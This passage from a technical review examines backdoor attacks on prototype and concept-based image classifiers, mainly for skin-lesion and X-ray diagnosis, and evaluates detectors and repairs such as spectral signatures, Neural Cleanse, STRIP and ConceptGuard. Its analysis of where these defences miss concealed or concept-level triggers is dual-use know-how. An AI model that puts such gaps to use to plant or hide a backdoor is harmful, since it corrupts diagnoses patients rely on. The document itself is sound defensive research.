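Nauta and colleagues had more success with PIP-Net on skin photographs. Not retraining on the biased data may have helped, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because removing the backdoor prototype in the other study achieved little even before retraining. PIP-Net's cues may also be easier to isolate because its training encourages each image part to activate a single prototype. Neither team tested the other's architecture on the same images.

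Since pruning failed, Gautam and colleagues tried to clean the training data. They made a PRP map for each of the affected class's ten prototypes on every image in that class, and a clustering algorithm used all ten maps to sort the images into two groups. Their most reliable algorithm, Co-Reg, put 99.6% of images in the right group when half of the stop signs carried the square, 94.5% when a fifth did, and 99.4% for the backdoor. Another algorithm, CoMVC, sorted only 66.9% of the backdoor images correctly. An older method that uses one map per image reached 97.6% on the backdoor in Gautam and colleagues' 2021 preprint, but 83.2% in the published version.

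The backdoor result may overstate what the method can do. The altered images were stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, so the algorithm could have separated them from the real speed-limit signs without relying on the square. Anyone browsing the speed-limit images would also notice the stop signs, whereas a few melanomas among thousands of benign lesions would be much harder to spot. The algorithm produces two groups even from clean data, so a person has to examine both and decide whether either is suspicious.

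Gautam and colleagues propose deleting the suspect images and retraining. They report how well the algorithms sorted the images, but not the accuracy of a network retrained on the cleaned data. Their results therefore do not show whether the altered images left in the data would be enough to restore the backdoor.

### Corrections by people

Other researchers have tried to retrain a network so that it stops using whatever a person has marked as irrelevant. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed ProtoPDebug, which shows a user each ProtoPNet prototype together with the training images that activate it most. If the user judges that a prototype responds to an irrelevant feature, the program cuts out the highlighted region and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. The user can also mark good prototypes to keep. Further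 training then penalises

$$\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in P_y,\ f \in F_y} \text{act}(p, f),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ the forbidden examples for that class, and $\text{act}$ the similarity score. The penalty falls on the prototype that responds most strongly to a forbidden example. The user reviews the new prototypes and repeats the process until none look wrong.

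Bontempelli and colleagues report that this method corrected ProtoPNets better than earlier methods and required less annotation. But it assumes that false cues appear as recognisable prototypes, and the traffic-sign experiments show that a cue can be spread over prototypes that look normal. Bontempelli and colleagues also warn that a malicious annotator could use this kind of feedback to corrupt the model, and they recommend giving access only to trusted people. A hospital should therefore not let the firm that supplied a network also review its prototypes.

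Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, introduced CBDebug, which works on both prototype and concept models. Enouen and Galhotra presented it at the 2026 ICLR conference. The user marks unwanted concepts, and the program removes them and measures how strongly each training image shows them. It then gives each image a weight, so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the label. Ideally, an image with concept value $c$ and label $y$ gets the weight

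$$u = \frac{P(c)\,P(y)}{P(c,y)}.$$

CBDebug estimates this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept values and labels from pairs with shuffled labels.

Suppose a dataset has 500 benign and 500 malignant lesions, and 250 of the benign ones have a coloured patch. CBDebug gives benign images a weight of 0.5 if they have a patch and 1.5 if they don't, and gives all malignant images 0.75. The patch still occurs only with benign lesions, because weighting can't create a malignant image with a patch. CBDebug therefore also alters images. For PIP-Net, it pastes in pieces of the unwanted prototypes and keeps the original label. Pasting patches onto malignant images would break the link between patches and benign lesions, but CBDebug mainly alters images with low weights, which here are the benign images that already have a patch.

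Six computer science students chose the concepts to remove. They worked with two datasets, one of waterbirds and landbirds that mostly appear against matching backgrounds, and one of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. They reviewed PIP-Net and a post-hoc concept model, which adds named concepts to a trained image-and-text network. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

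| Model and images | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | ProtoPDebug | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 57.3% |
| Concept model, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | not applicable | 51.9% |
| Concept model, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | not applicable | 89.3% |

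CBDebug improved all four models, but PIP-Net's accuracy on its worst group of birds was still about 14 percentage points below its average of 93.7%, so it probably still used the background. Ordinary retraining sometimes replaced one false cue with another. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "lake" from the concept model, it learned to use "water" and "bamboo" instead. The concept model's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points around its 51.9% on birds.

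The only medical test used skin photographs with seven known cues, including rulers, ink marks and coloured patches. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, replaced the human reviewers. The test measured AUROC, the probability that the concept model scores a random malignant image above a random benign one. Guessing gives 50%. CBDebug raised AUROC from 39.3% to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, so the repaired model was still little better than guessing.

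### Why a planted trigger may be harder to find

The table compares five cues in prototype networks. The last is the trigger in the backdoored skin network whose prototypes Baniecki and Biecek displayed.

| Cue | How common in the inspected images | Visible in prototypes | Known in advance | Network trained to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patches on skin photographs | half of benign images | yes, 43 | yes | no |
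| Emergency-room view of the hip | not reported | yes, 20 | apparently not | no |
| Yellow square as an accidental cue | every stop sign | partly, 2 | yes | no |
| Yellow square as a backdoor | 15% of stop signs | yes, 1 | yes | no |
| Corner patch as a backdoor | absent | no | yes | yes |

Accidental cues are usually common in an auditor's images. About 8,500 of the benign skin photographs used for training contained a coloured patch, so the ten pictures that illustrate a patch prototype could easily all show one. But a client who receives a finished backdoored network may have no images that contain the trigger, and PRP cannot highlight a trigger that isn't in the image.

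A rare trigger is also less likely to get its own prototype. PIP-Net's training objective requires every prototype to appear in each batch, and Nauta and colleagues used batches of 64 images. If 1% of the images carry the trigger, the probability that a batch contains none is

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53.$$

A prototype that responded only to the trigger would therefore miss more than half of the batches. Training should favour prototypes that respond to both the trigger and ordinary image parts, and these prototypes are harder to recognise. This prediction follows from the training objective, but no one appears to have tested it.

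A concept model with a fixed list of concepts may have none that matches the trigger. The students could remove "beach" because it was on the list, and Enouen and Galhotra had deliberately added possible false cues to that list. Concept-level triggers, by contrast, consist of valid concepts, such as a white belly, which a reviewer would have no reason to remove.

In most of these studies, the researchers also knew what they were looking for. Nauta and colleagues had masks of the coloured patches and could paste patches into new images to confirm the shortcut. Gautam and colleagues had inserted the yellow square themselves, and Enouen and Galhotra told the students to look for misleading concepts. People found the hip view without such help, but it was a familiar type of X-ray with an obvious medical explanation. An auditor who sees an odd prototype in a backdoored network may not know whether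 it matters, and cannot test it without a copy of the trigger.

Finally, nobody had trained the networks that learned accidental cues to hide those cues, as an attacker does in the disguising attack on PIP-Net. Gautam and colleagues did not train their network to hide its backdoor either, and one prototype showed it. We cannot tell from Baniecki and Biecek's skin network how much concealment matters, because they illustrated its prototypes with clean images, which could not have shown the trigger whether or not the network was trained to hide it.

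## Do general backdoor detectors work on these models?

In the skin network that Baniecki and Biecek displayed, no prototype picture contained the trigger, because none of the images that supplied the pictures did. A client's test set is likely to have the same gap. Suppose one image in 10,000 carries the trigger. The probability that a test set of 2,000 images contains none is

$$0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.82.$$

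A client would need about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of including even one, and one extra error would be hard to notice among the thousands that a network with 87% accuracy would make on those images.

Researchers have therefore built detectors that look for side effects of a backdoor. Four of the best known date from 2018 and 2019, and they differ in what the defender needs to run them.

| Detector | What the defender needs | What the detector measures |
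|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | the training data and the trained model | whether a class splits into two distinct groups inside the network |
| Spectral signatures | the training data and the trained model | how far each image lies along the direction in which its class varies most |
| Neural Cleanse | the model and some clean images | whether one class needs an unusually small trigger |
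| STRIP | the running model, its incoming images and some clean images | whether a prediction survives when other images are blended in |

A hospital that trains its own network on images from partner clinics can use all four detectors, but one that buys a finished network can use only Neural Cleanse and STRIP. The detectors were originally tested on ordinary networks, so most of the findings below on prototype and concept models are inferred from the models' architecture. The exception is a test of Neural Cleanse on CAT, the attack that plants a trigger through the concept labels.

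### Activation clustering

A backdoored network gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but relies on different features to do so. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for that difference in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. They train a network on the untrusted data, run the same data through it and record this layer's values for every image. They then sort the images by class, compress the values to ten components and use a clustering algorithm to divide each class into two groups.

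Clean classes also split into two groups, so the defender needs a way to recognise a suspicious one. One clue is relative size, since clean classes often split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas in a poisoned class the smaller group usually matched the altered images. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. The most reliable test is to retrain the network without one group and then use it to classify that group. If $l$ of the group's images receive their recorded label and $p$ receive the most common other label, the group is suspicious when $l/p$ is below 1.

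The researchers tested this on road signs, using stop signs with a sticker that they had labelled as speed limits. Clustering perfectly separated altered from genuine images when 15% or 33% of the images were altered. They could not plant the backdoor with 10% or less altered, so the test did not cover a subtle attack. The silhouette score was little help, at 0.13 for the poisoned speed-limit class and 0.11 for the clean one, and 0.09 for warning signs in both cases. The retraining test worked much better, with ratios of 0.13 and 0 for the poisoned classes and 3.54 and 5.83 for the clean ones.

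The layer to read would be the presence scores in a PIP-Net, the similarity scores in a ProtoPNet, and the concept scores in a concept model whose second stage is a single layer. This could make an alarm easier to investigate than in an ordinary network, because the defender could see which prototypes or concepts distinguish the suspicious group.

A disguised backdoor might even be easier to find this way. The disguising attack on PIP-Net keeps a triggered melanoma's encoding close to that of the same melanoma without the trigger, so the triggered image should stand out among images labelled benign. But only someone who controls the training can add the disguise, and an outside trainer has no reason to hand over the triggered images.

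The method also assumes that the attacker has altered less than half of a class. CAT breaks this assumption on bird data, where even a poisoning rate of 2% makes about 80% of the target species' photographs false. A defender who deleted the smaller group would then remove the real photographs. The retraining test doesn't depend on group size and might still identify the false ones. With two equally common diagnoses, the assumption would hold even at a poisoning rate of 10%, because the altered images would remain a clear minority.

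### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, treat altered images as outliers. Because the trigger alone predicts the false label, training encourages the network to amplify it, which shifts all triggered images in a common direction. For each class, the method computes the average internal representation $\bar r$ and the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most. The outlier score of image $i$ is

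$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, 250 altered images were enough to make a backdoor work on more than 90% of triggered images. After removal and retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's.

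The defender has to guess the largest number of images the attacker could have altered, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. If the guess is 250 and a class has 5,000 images, the method removes 375 of them, of which at least 125 are clean if the guess is correct. In a medical collection, the removed images could well be the unusual cases that are most important for training.

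Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the altered and clean images are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the altered share of a class and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The squared distance between the two group averages must then be at least

$$\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to lie 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the images are altered, and 35 apart when 0.5% are. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the guarantee is weakest against an attacker who alters few images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, leave altered and clean images poorly separated. Tran and colleagues included some single-pixel triggers in their tests, so the evidence is mixed.

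On medical data, accidental cues may interfere with detection. Among benign skin photographs, the direction of greatest variation may separate images with and without a coloured calibration patch, so a detector may miss a rare planted trigger that lies in another direction. Prototype networks seem especially prone to this problem, since a PIP-Net can have dozens of prototypes for such patches.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated training, builds on the method but uses the score without squaring it and flags images that score far above the average. This needs care, because the procedure that finds $v$ could equally return the opposite direction, which would give the altered images the lowest scores.

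### Neural Cleanse and the two-class problem

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images from other classes to that class, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. An attacker's target class should need a much smaller pattern than the others because the backdoor provides a shortcut to it.

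To decide what counts as much smaller, the method compares the size $n_k$ of each class's pattern with the median size $m$. The anomaly index is

$$A_k = \frac{|n_k - m|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |n_j - m|}.$$

The denominator measures how far a typical class lies from the median. The defender flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

With two classes, this calculation gives both classes an index of 0.67 whenever their pattern sizes differ. Suppose it takes a pattern of 40 pixels to make a skin network answer "benign" and 400 to make it answer "malignant". The median is 220, both classes lie 180 from it, and the typical distance is also 180, so both indices are 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a network that has only these two classes. All of the backdoored PIP-Nets in Baniecki and Biecek's study had two classes.

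With a third class, the detector can raise an alarm, but not reliably. If the pattern sizes are 40, 400 and 420, the smallest has an index of 12.1. If the largest is 800 instead, the index of the smallest falls back to 0.67, although its pattern has not changed.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, name disease diagnosis as one of the tasks with too few classes for such comparisons. Their alternative method examines each class separately. It finds a small change that flips the prediction for one clean image, then applies that change to other images of the same class. The change should seldom work on the other images if the network is clean, but if the network is backdoored, the search may find the trigger, which works on nearly all of them.

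The statistic, called expected transferability, is the average share of other images that flip. Xiang and colleagues show that it equals

$$ET = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}),$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that, for two random images, each one's change also flips the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ is the probability that neither does. If these probabilities are 80% and 5%, the statistic is 0.875. If they are 5% and 80%, it is 0.125. The defender flags a backdoor above 0.5, a threshold that requires no comparison with other classes or with a clean network.

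The researchers made 145 two-class problems from six collections of small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. With only 20 clean images per class, the detector's version for triggers added to the image's existing pixel values found 136 of 145 backdoors and flagged none of 145 clean networks. The version for patches, which replace part of the image, found 103 of 105 backdoors but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean networks. If one in a hundred purchased networks had a backdoor, about nine in ten alarms from the patch version would be false. A hospital could therefore treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a backdoor.

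The method looks well suited to the PIP-Net attacks. These attacks flip diagnoses in both directions, and many of Xiang and colleagues' test networks also had a backdoor towards each class. The method needs only the network's predictions and a way to search for small changes, so prototypes should not interfere with it. However, none of the 145 problems used medical images.

### Neural Cleanse on a backdoored concept model

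Lai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on one CAT model with 200 bird species. They had altered 10% of the training data, used 20 trigger concepts and chosen class 0 as the target. The table gives some of their results.

| Class | Pattern size | Anomaly index | Compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real target) | 25,233 | 1.04 | larger |
| 2 | 25,490 | 2.51 | larger |
| 8 | 25,054 | 0.01 | about equal |
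| 16 | 24,659 | 2.24 | smaller |
| 44 | 24,596 | 2.60 | smaller |

Neural Cleanse flagged classes 16 and 44 but missed the real target, class 0. The published indices imply a median pattern size of about 25,051, so class 0 needed a slightly larger pattern than a typical class and was not close to being flagged.

The two classes were probably flagged by chance. If pattern sizes in a clean network followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would be small enough to be flagged, or four or five out of 200. An index threshold of 2 will therefore nearly always flag something in a network with 200 classes, though it can never flag a two-class network.

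The pattern sizes suggest that the search found no shortcut to any class. The images were 256 by 256 pixels, so if the size counts each pixel once, a reconstructed "trigger" of size 25,000 covers about 38% of the image. The smallest and largest patterns in the published results differ in size by less than 4%.

A search over pixels can easily miss a concept-level trigger. To activate the backdoor, one fixed pattern would have to push 20 concept scores towards their chosen values in photographs of many different birds. CAT's training photographs contain no such pattern, so there is no reason to expect the model to have learned one. Lai and colleagues did activate their trigger through photographs, but they computed a separate change for each one.

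Their explanation is that the trigger is a valid, if rare, combination of concepts and so does not look like an outlier. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and report no result for a clean one. That model was attacked with plain CAT, not with CAT+, the stronger attack they also discuss. The experiment shows that Neural Cleanse can miss this kind of backdoor, but not how often it does.

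A defender who has the concept model could run the same search on the second stage, where the trigger is, and look for the smallest change in concept scores that sends most birds to one class. This might work against CAT, whose trigger consists of concepts that barely matter in a clean model. CAT+ would be harder to find because it picks concepts typical of the target class, and a clean model should respond to those too.

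### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each image as it arrives. The program blends copies of it with randomly chosen clean images and classifies every blend. If the original is a clean stop sign, the predictions should vary with the image blended in. If it carries a trigger that forces one class, the network should keep predicting that class. The program measures the variation as the average entropy of the predictions,

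$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. Low entropy suggests a trigger.

When Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean images, fewer than 1% of triggered images got through in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. STRIP also works against large triggers, where they consider Neural Cleanse limited. It uses only the model's final predictions, so it would run on a prototype or concept model without changes, though the extra classifications for each image could be a problem in a moving car.

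STRIP relies on the trigger forcing the same class on every input, but the PIP-Net triggers turn benign into malignant and malignant into benign. If STRIP blends a triggered melanoma with other lesions, the network may reverse the diagnosis it would otherwise give each blend. Its predictions would then vary about as much as those for a clean image, and STRIP would not flag the image.

Having only two classes also narrows the range in which a threshold can be set. Entropy can reach 5.4 bits with the 43 classes of German traffic signs, but only 1 bit with two classes. A clean image of an obvious melanoma might keep a 95% probability of malignancy in every blend and look suspicious just because its entropy is 0.29 bits.

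STRIP would probably miss CAT as well. Blending another bird into a photograph would tend to destroy the faint changes that activate CAT's trigger, so the predictions would vary as they do for a clean photograph.

### Later evaluations

The original papers mostly report excellent results, but the detectors have performed worse in wider tests. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. The table gives the average attack success rate after they applied spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes. The middle column is a calculation that assumes the attacker relabels all altered images as one class.

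| Poisoning rate | Altered share of the target class | Attack success after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% |

Much of this failure has the same cause as the problem with CAT. Spectral signatures require the altered images to be a minority of their class, and with 100 classes an attacker can break that condition by altering just over 1% of the data. But at 0.5%, where the condition holds, the backdoor still worked on two in five triggered images. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well some of the defences can work.

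In tests on sets of ten backdoored networks, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors found simple patch triggers in several architectures but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves every training label correct. A clinic could carry out such an attack without leaving any mislabelled images for an auditor to find.

The experiments did not include activation clustering or STRIP, although STRIP is one of the defences researchers most often use for comparison. They also did not include prototype networks, concept models or medical images. Of the datasets tested, ImageNet was the closest match to medical images in size and variety, and most defences tested on it either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. Only Metasift kept attack success near zero with usable accuracy, but it selects clean data before training, so a client who buys a finished network cannot apply it.

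Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) also write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that cryptographic theory shows no efficient algorithm can find certain backdoors, even with full access to the network's weights.

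## What do defences built on concepts or prototypes add?

The general detectors treat a concept model like any other network. ConceptGuard instead uses the names of the concepts to break up a concept-level trigger. It appears to be the only published defence designed for backdoors in concept models. *Guarding the Gate*, the November 2024 preprint that introduced it, seems to have no peer-reviewed version. Four of ConceptGuard's six designers also developed the CAT attack. In their April 2026 article on CAT, Lai and colleagues still write that concept models lack provably effective defences.

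### How ConceptGuard splits up a trigger

ConceptGuard first converts each concept's name into a vector, so that names with related meanings get similar vectors. To improve the vectors, the researchers rewrote the names as ordinary phrases. The bird concept "has_bill_shape::dagger" became "Bill shape is dagger", and GPT-4 expanded the animal concept "meat" into a sentence about diet. A clustering algorithm then divides the concepts into non-overlapping groups.

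Next, the program makes one copy of the training data for each group, with all the images and class labels but only that group's concept values. It trains a separate concept model, with its own encoder, on each copy. Each model then votes on the class of a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list.

Suppose the concepts are split into three groups and the trigger is "olive eyes". Only the classifier trained on the group that includes eye colour learns from the altered values, so the other two can outvote it.

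The same reasoning leads to a certificate. A corrupted classifier does the most damage by taking its vote away from the winning class and giving it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. A trigger concept can corrupt only the classifier whose group contains it, so a trigger of $|e|$ concepts can narrow the lead by at most $2|e|$. If $N_l$ is the number of votes for class $l$ and $y$ is the winning class, the prediction cannot change as long as

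$$|e| \le \frac{N_y - \max_{l \ne y}\big(N_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l]\big)}{2}.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[y>l]$ is 1 if class $l$ would win a tie against $y$, and 0 otherwise. The certified trigger size is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition.

Suppose seven classifiers vote 5 to 2. If one of the five changes its vote, the count is 4 to 3 and the prediction stays the same. If two change, it is 3 to 4 and the prediction changes. The formula gives 1.5, or 1 if the runner-up would win a tie, so the certified size is one concept either way.

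### What the certificate covers

The certified sizes are far smaller than the triggers in the experiments, which consisted of 20 concepts for the bird models and 17 for the animal models. ConceptGuard used four groups for the bird models, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most two trigger concepts, or one if another class would win a tie. With the six groups used for the animal models, these limits rise to three and two.

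ConceptGuard would need at least 40 classifiers, all in agreement, to certify a prediction against a trigger of 20 concepts. Splitting the 116 bird concepts among 40 classifiers would give each about three, so they would probably disagree often.

Grouping concepts by meaning could help if the trigger concepts happened to be related. If all 20 described the wings and ended up in one group, they would corrupt only one classifier. But an attacker who knows the concept names can run the same clustering and choose concepts from every group. Even if the attacker chose 20 concepts at random, the chance of missing at least one group would be below 1% with four groups of 29 concepts each.

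*Guarding the Gate* also defines certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified size is at least as large as the trigger. A second version gives a less pessimistic estimate by accounting for one trigger corrupting the same groups in every image. The preprint reports no figures for either version, but certified accuracy under the main definition would be zero for the triggers in its experiments.

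The proof has a more basic gap. It counts a classifier as corrupted only if its group contains a trigger concept, and assumes that the others vote as they would after training on clean data. That assumption is wrong because CAT also falsifies class labels, and every classifier learns from all of them.

In the example with seven classifiers, a trigger of one concept might turn a vote of 5 to 2 into 4 to 3. If the false labels also change one other classifier's vote, the result becomes 3 to 4, and the prediction changes even though the trigger is no larger than the certified size.

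This appears to matter in practice, since poisoning lowered the measured clean accuracy of all four bird classifiers by 4.1 to 5.7 percentage points and of all six animal classifiers by 1.1 to 3.4 points. Either every group contained trigger concepts, in which case the certificate offers no guarantee, or the false labels alone reduced accuracy.

The certificate does hold against an attacker who changes concept values but leaves the class labels correct. Lai and colleagues define a version of CAT that does this by altering only examples already in the target class, but concentrate on the version with false labels. Small triggers of this kind could matter in medicine. Five classifiers that each judge a separate pair of ten X-ray findings could withstand a trigger that changes two findings if they all agreed, because the vote would fall only from 5–0 to 3–2.

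Even then, the certificate covers only changes to the concept values. All the classifiers receive the same image, and joint training on false class labels could teach each to respond to a patch in the corner.

### ConceptGuard's measured results

The main experiments poisoned 5% of the training data and measured attack success with the trigger written into the concept scores. The table compares a single concept model with ConceptGuard.

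| Images and attack | Clean accuracy, single model | Clean accuracy, ConceptGuard | Attack success, single model | Attack success, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, CAT | 78.01% | 78.75% | 44.66% | 11.55% |
| Birds, CAT+ | 78.66% | 78.56% | 89.68% | 17.16% |
| Animals, CAT | 87.86% | 91.20% | 48.24% | 13.68% |
| Animals, CAT+ | 88.32% | 91.21% | 63.81% | 9.24% |

ConceptGuard cut attack success by about three-quarters or more in each case. Clean accuracy stayed about the same on birds and rose on animals, though another table in the preprint gives animal accuracies one percentage point lower. Without an attack, the defence raised accuracy from 81.65% to 83.03% on birds and from 90.46% to 91.30% on animals.

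These reductions are useful even though the certificate doesn't cover them. With four groups, each bird classifier receives about five of the 20 trigger concepts on average, and CAT+ generally works less well with fewer concepts. The attack must also push at least two classifiers towards the same wrong class to win the vote.

But voting alone may explain part of the benefit. Several separately trained networks usually make fewer errors together than one, and some of them may learn a backdoor less reliably than others. The researchers attribute the gain to ConceptGuard's design, but they did not test a vote among concept models that each use the full list of concepts, so it is unclear how much the grouping contributes.

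The result also depends heavily on the number of groups. The table shows attack success on the animal models at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Number of groups | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 48.24% | 63.81% |
| 3 | 28.84% | 57.56% |
| 4 | 48.77% | 5.36% |
| 5 | 10.54% | 67.54% |
| 6 | 13.68% | 9.24% |
| 10 | 3.73% | 5.15% |

With four groups the defence had no effect on CAT, and with five it had no effect on CAT+. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success, so they cannot tell how many groups will work. More groups look safer on this data, but training time grows roughly in proportion. When 10% of the bird data was poisoned, more groups did not reliably help, and CAT+ succeeded on 28.24% of images with five groups and 43.93% with ten.

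In a test of 13 target species, ConceptGuard reduced the average success rate of CAT attacks from 48% to 14% and of CAT+ attacks from 59% to 16%. The preprint gives a poisoning rate of 5% for this test, but the unprotected models probably had 10% of their data poisoned, which would exaggerate the benefit. Their clean accuracy of about 75% matches the other results at 10% poisoning, while the protected models' accuracy of about 80% matches the results at 5%.

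### What a vote does to the explanation

ConceptGuard still produces a score for every concept, but no single calculation connects all the scores to the diagnosis. A doctor would see several short lists of findings, each used for a separate vote on the diagnosis. The classifiers in these experiments also have a hidden layer between the concepts and the class, so a doctor couldn't work out even one list's vote by adding up its weighted findings. *Guarding the Gate* states that the defence preserves interpretability but reports no test of the explanations.

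Corrections also become weaker. If a doctor enters a missed bone spur, only the classifier responsible for that finding can change its vote, and the diagnosis changes only if that vote is decisive. A classifier cannot directly combine findings from two groups, such as an irregular border and several colours.

However, disagreement among the classifiers could be useful. If one group's classifier is repeatedly the only one to vote "benign", an auditor could start by checking that group's concept labels. No one seems to have tried this.

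The grouping may not suit medicine. The researchers tested only on birds and animals, and they acknowledge that distances between names may be a poor guide to which concepts are related in specialised fields.

### Steering a backdoored network away from the target class

Two other defences protect ordinary networks using what their designers call prototypes. In both, a prototype is an average of the network's internal vectors for images of one class. It serves as a reference point during training, and users never see a picture of it.

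*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Adithya, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) repairs a network that already contains a backdoor. The defender needs the network's weights and clean images equal to about 5% of the original training set, which would be about 1,270 images for the skin collection that Baniecki and Biecek used. For the basic version, the defender also needs to know the attacker's target class, which Neural Cleanse may be able to identify.

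Their idea is that a trigger moves an image's internal vector from its true class towards the target class. The method computes the average vector $P_c$ of each class $c$ and the direction from there to the average of the target class, $V_c = P_t - P_c$. It then trains the network further on the clean images, using the objective

$$L = L_o + \lambda \cos\big(\nabla L_p,\; V_c\big), \qquad L_p = \lVert f(x) - P_c \rVert^2.$$

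Here $L_o$ is the usual classification error and $f(x)$ is the image's vector in the last convolutional layer. The gradient $\nabla L_p$ with respect to that vector points from the class average to the image, so the extra term is large when an image lies on the side of its class that faces the target.

For example, suppose the average malignant lesion is at (0, 0), and the average benign lesion, the attacker's target, is at (4, 0). A melanoma at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction from the malignant average to the benign one, which adds 7.1 to the objective with the researchers' standard $\lambda$ of 10. At (−1, 1), the term would be −7.1. Training minimises the objective, so it pushes melanomas away from the benign side. The images contain no triggers, so the repair works only if the trigger shifts images in roughly the same direction. Adithya and colleagues tested known triggers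 and found that they did this in the later layers of the network.

The tests covered patches, blended images, slight warping and several other triggers, mostly with 1% of the training data poisoned. The images were small everyday photographs, German traffic signs and celebrity faces. The table gives some of the results before and after the repair.

| Images and trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
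|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, small patch | 96.6% to 97.3% | 83.9% to 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, blended image | 98.7% to 86.2% | 96.3% to 0.7% |
| Traffic signs, slight warping | 98.0% to 97.1% | 82.1% to 0.3% |
| 200 kinds of everyday object, small patch | 57.1% to 48.5% | 94.9% to 18.4% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 93.3% to 71.7% | 86.2% to 5.0% |
| Faces, tattoo | 78.4% to 86.5% | 72.1% to 2.4% |

The repair nearly removed every backdoor from the traffic-sign networks, but for one trigger it lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. It was less effective with 200 classes. The face tests covered only ten people with roughly 40 to 50 images each, so those accuracies are imprecise. An older repair method, I-BAU, worked just as well against the small patch on traffic signs, but it left the sunglasses backdoor working on 82.9% of images.

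A variant that doesn't need the target class treats each class as the target in turn. It may suit two-class medical networks better, since Neural Cleanse cannot identify a target there. Adithya and colleagues tested it on backdoors that make a network label each of ten classes as the next one. Attack success fell from 85.1% to 1.0% for a small patch and from 81.5% to 10.5% for a larger one. With two classes, such a backdoor would swap them, as the PIP-Net attacks swap benign and malignant.

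They also repaired a network whose attacker had tried to make triggered images resemble clean ones internally. The disguising attack on PIP-Net does partly the same thing. The repair cut the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 0.3% with no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but they tested only one such attack, on small everyday photographs.

### Learning from untrusted images with a few trusted ones

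*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent a network from learning a backdoor. The method suits a hospital that trains its own network on images from outside clinics. The hospital needs about ten trusted images per class, or only about 20 for two diagnoses.

The network learns first from the trusted images alone, then from the untrusted data under two safeguards. The first compares each image with the average vector of every class. If a lesion image labelled "benign" lies closest to the malignant average, the program leaves it out of that round. The comparison also encourages an even spread of images across the classes, because early in training the network may place nearly all of them near one average. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell from 92% to 16% and attack success rose from 1% to 99%.

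The second safeguard gives each remaining image a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1. Images close to a trusted image of their recorded class get a weight of 1, and distant ones may get a negative weight. The training objective is

$$L = \sum_{i \in I_t} w_i \,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $I_t$ contains the images that passed the first check and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual classification error. A negative weight rewards the network for getting the recorded label wrong, so it unlearns that example.

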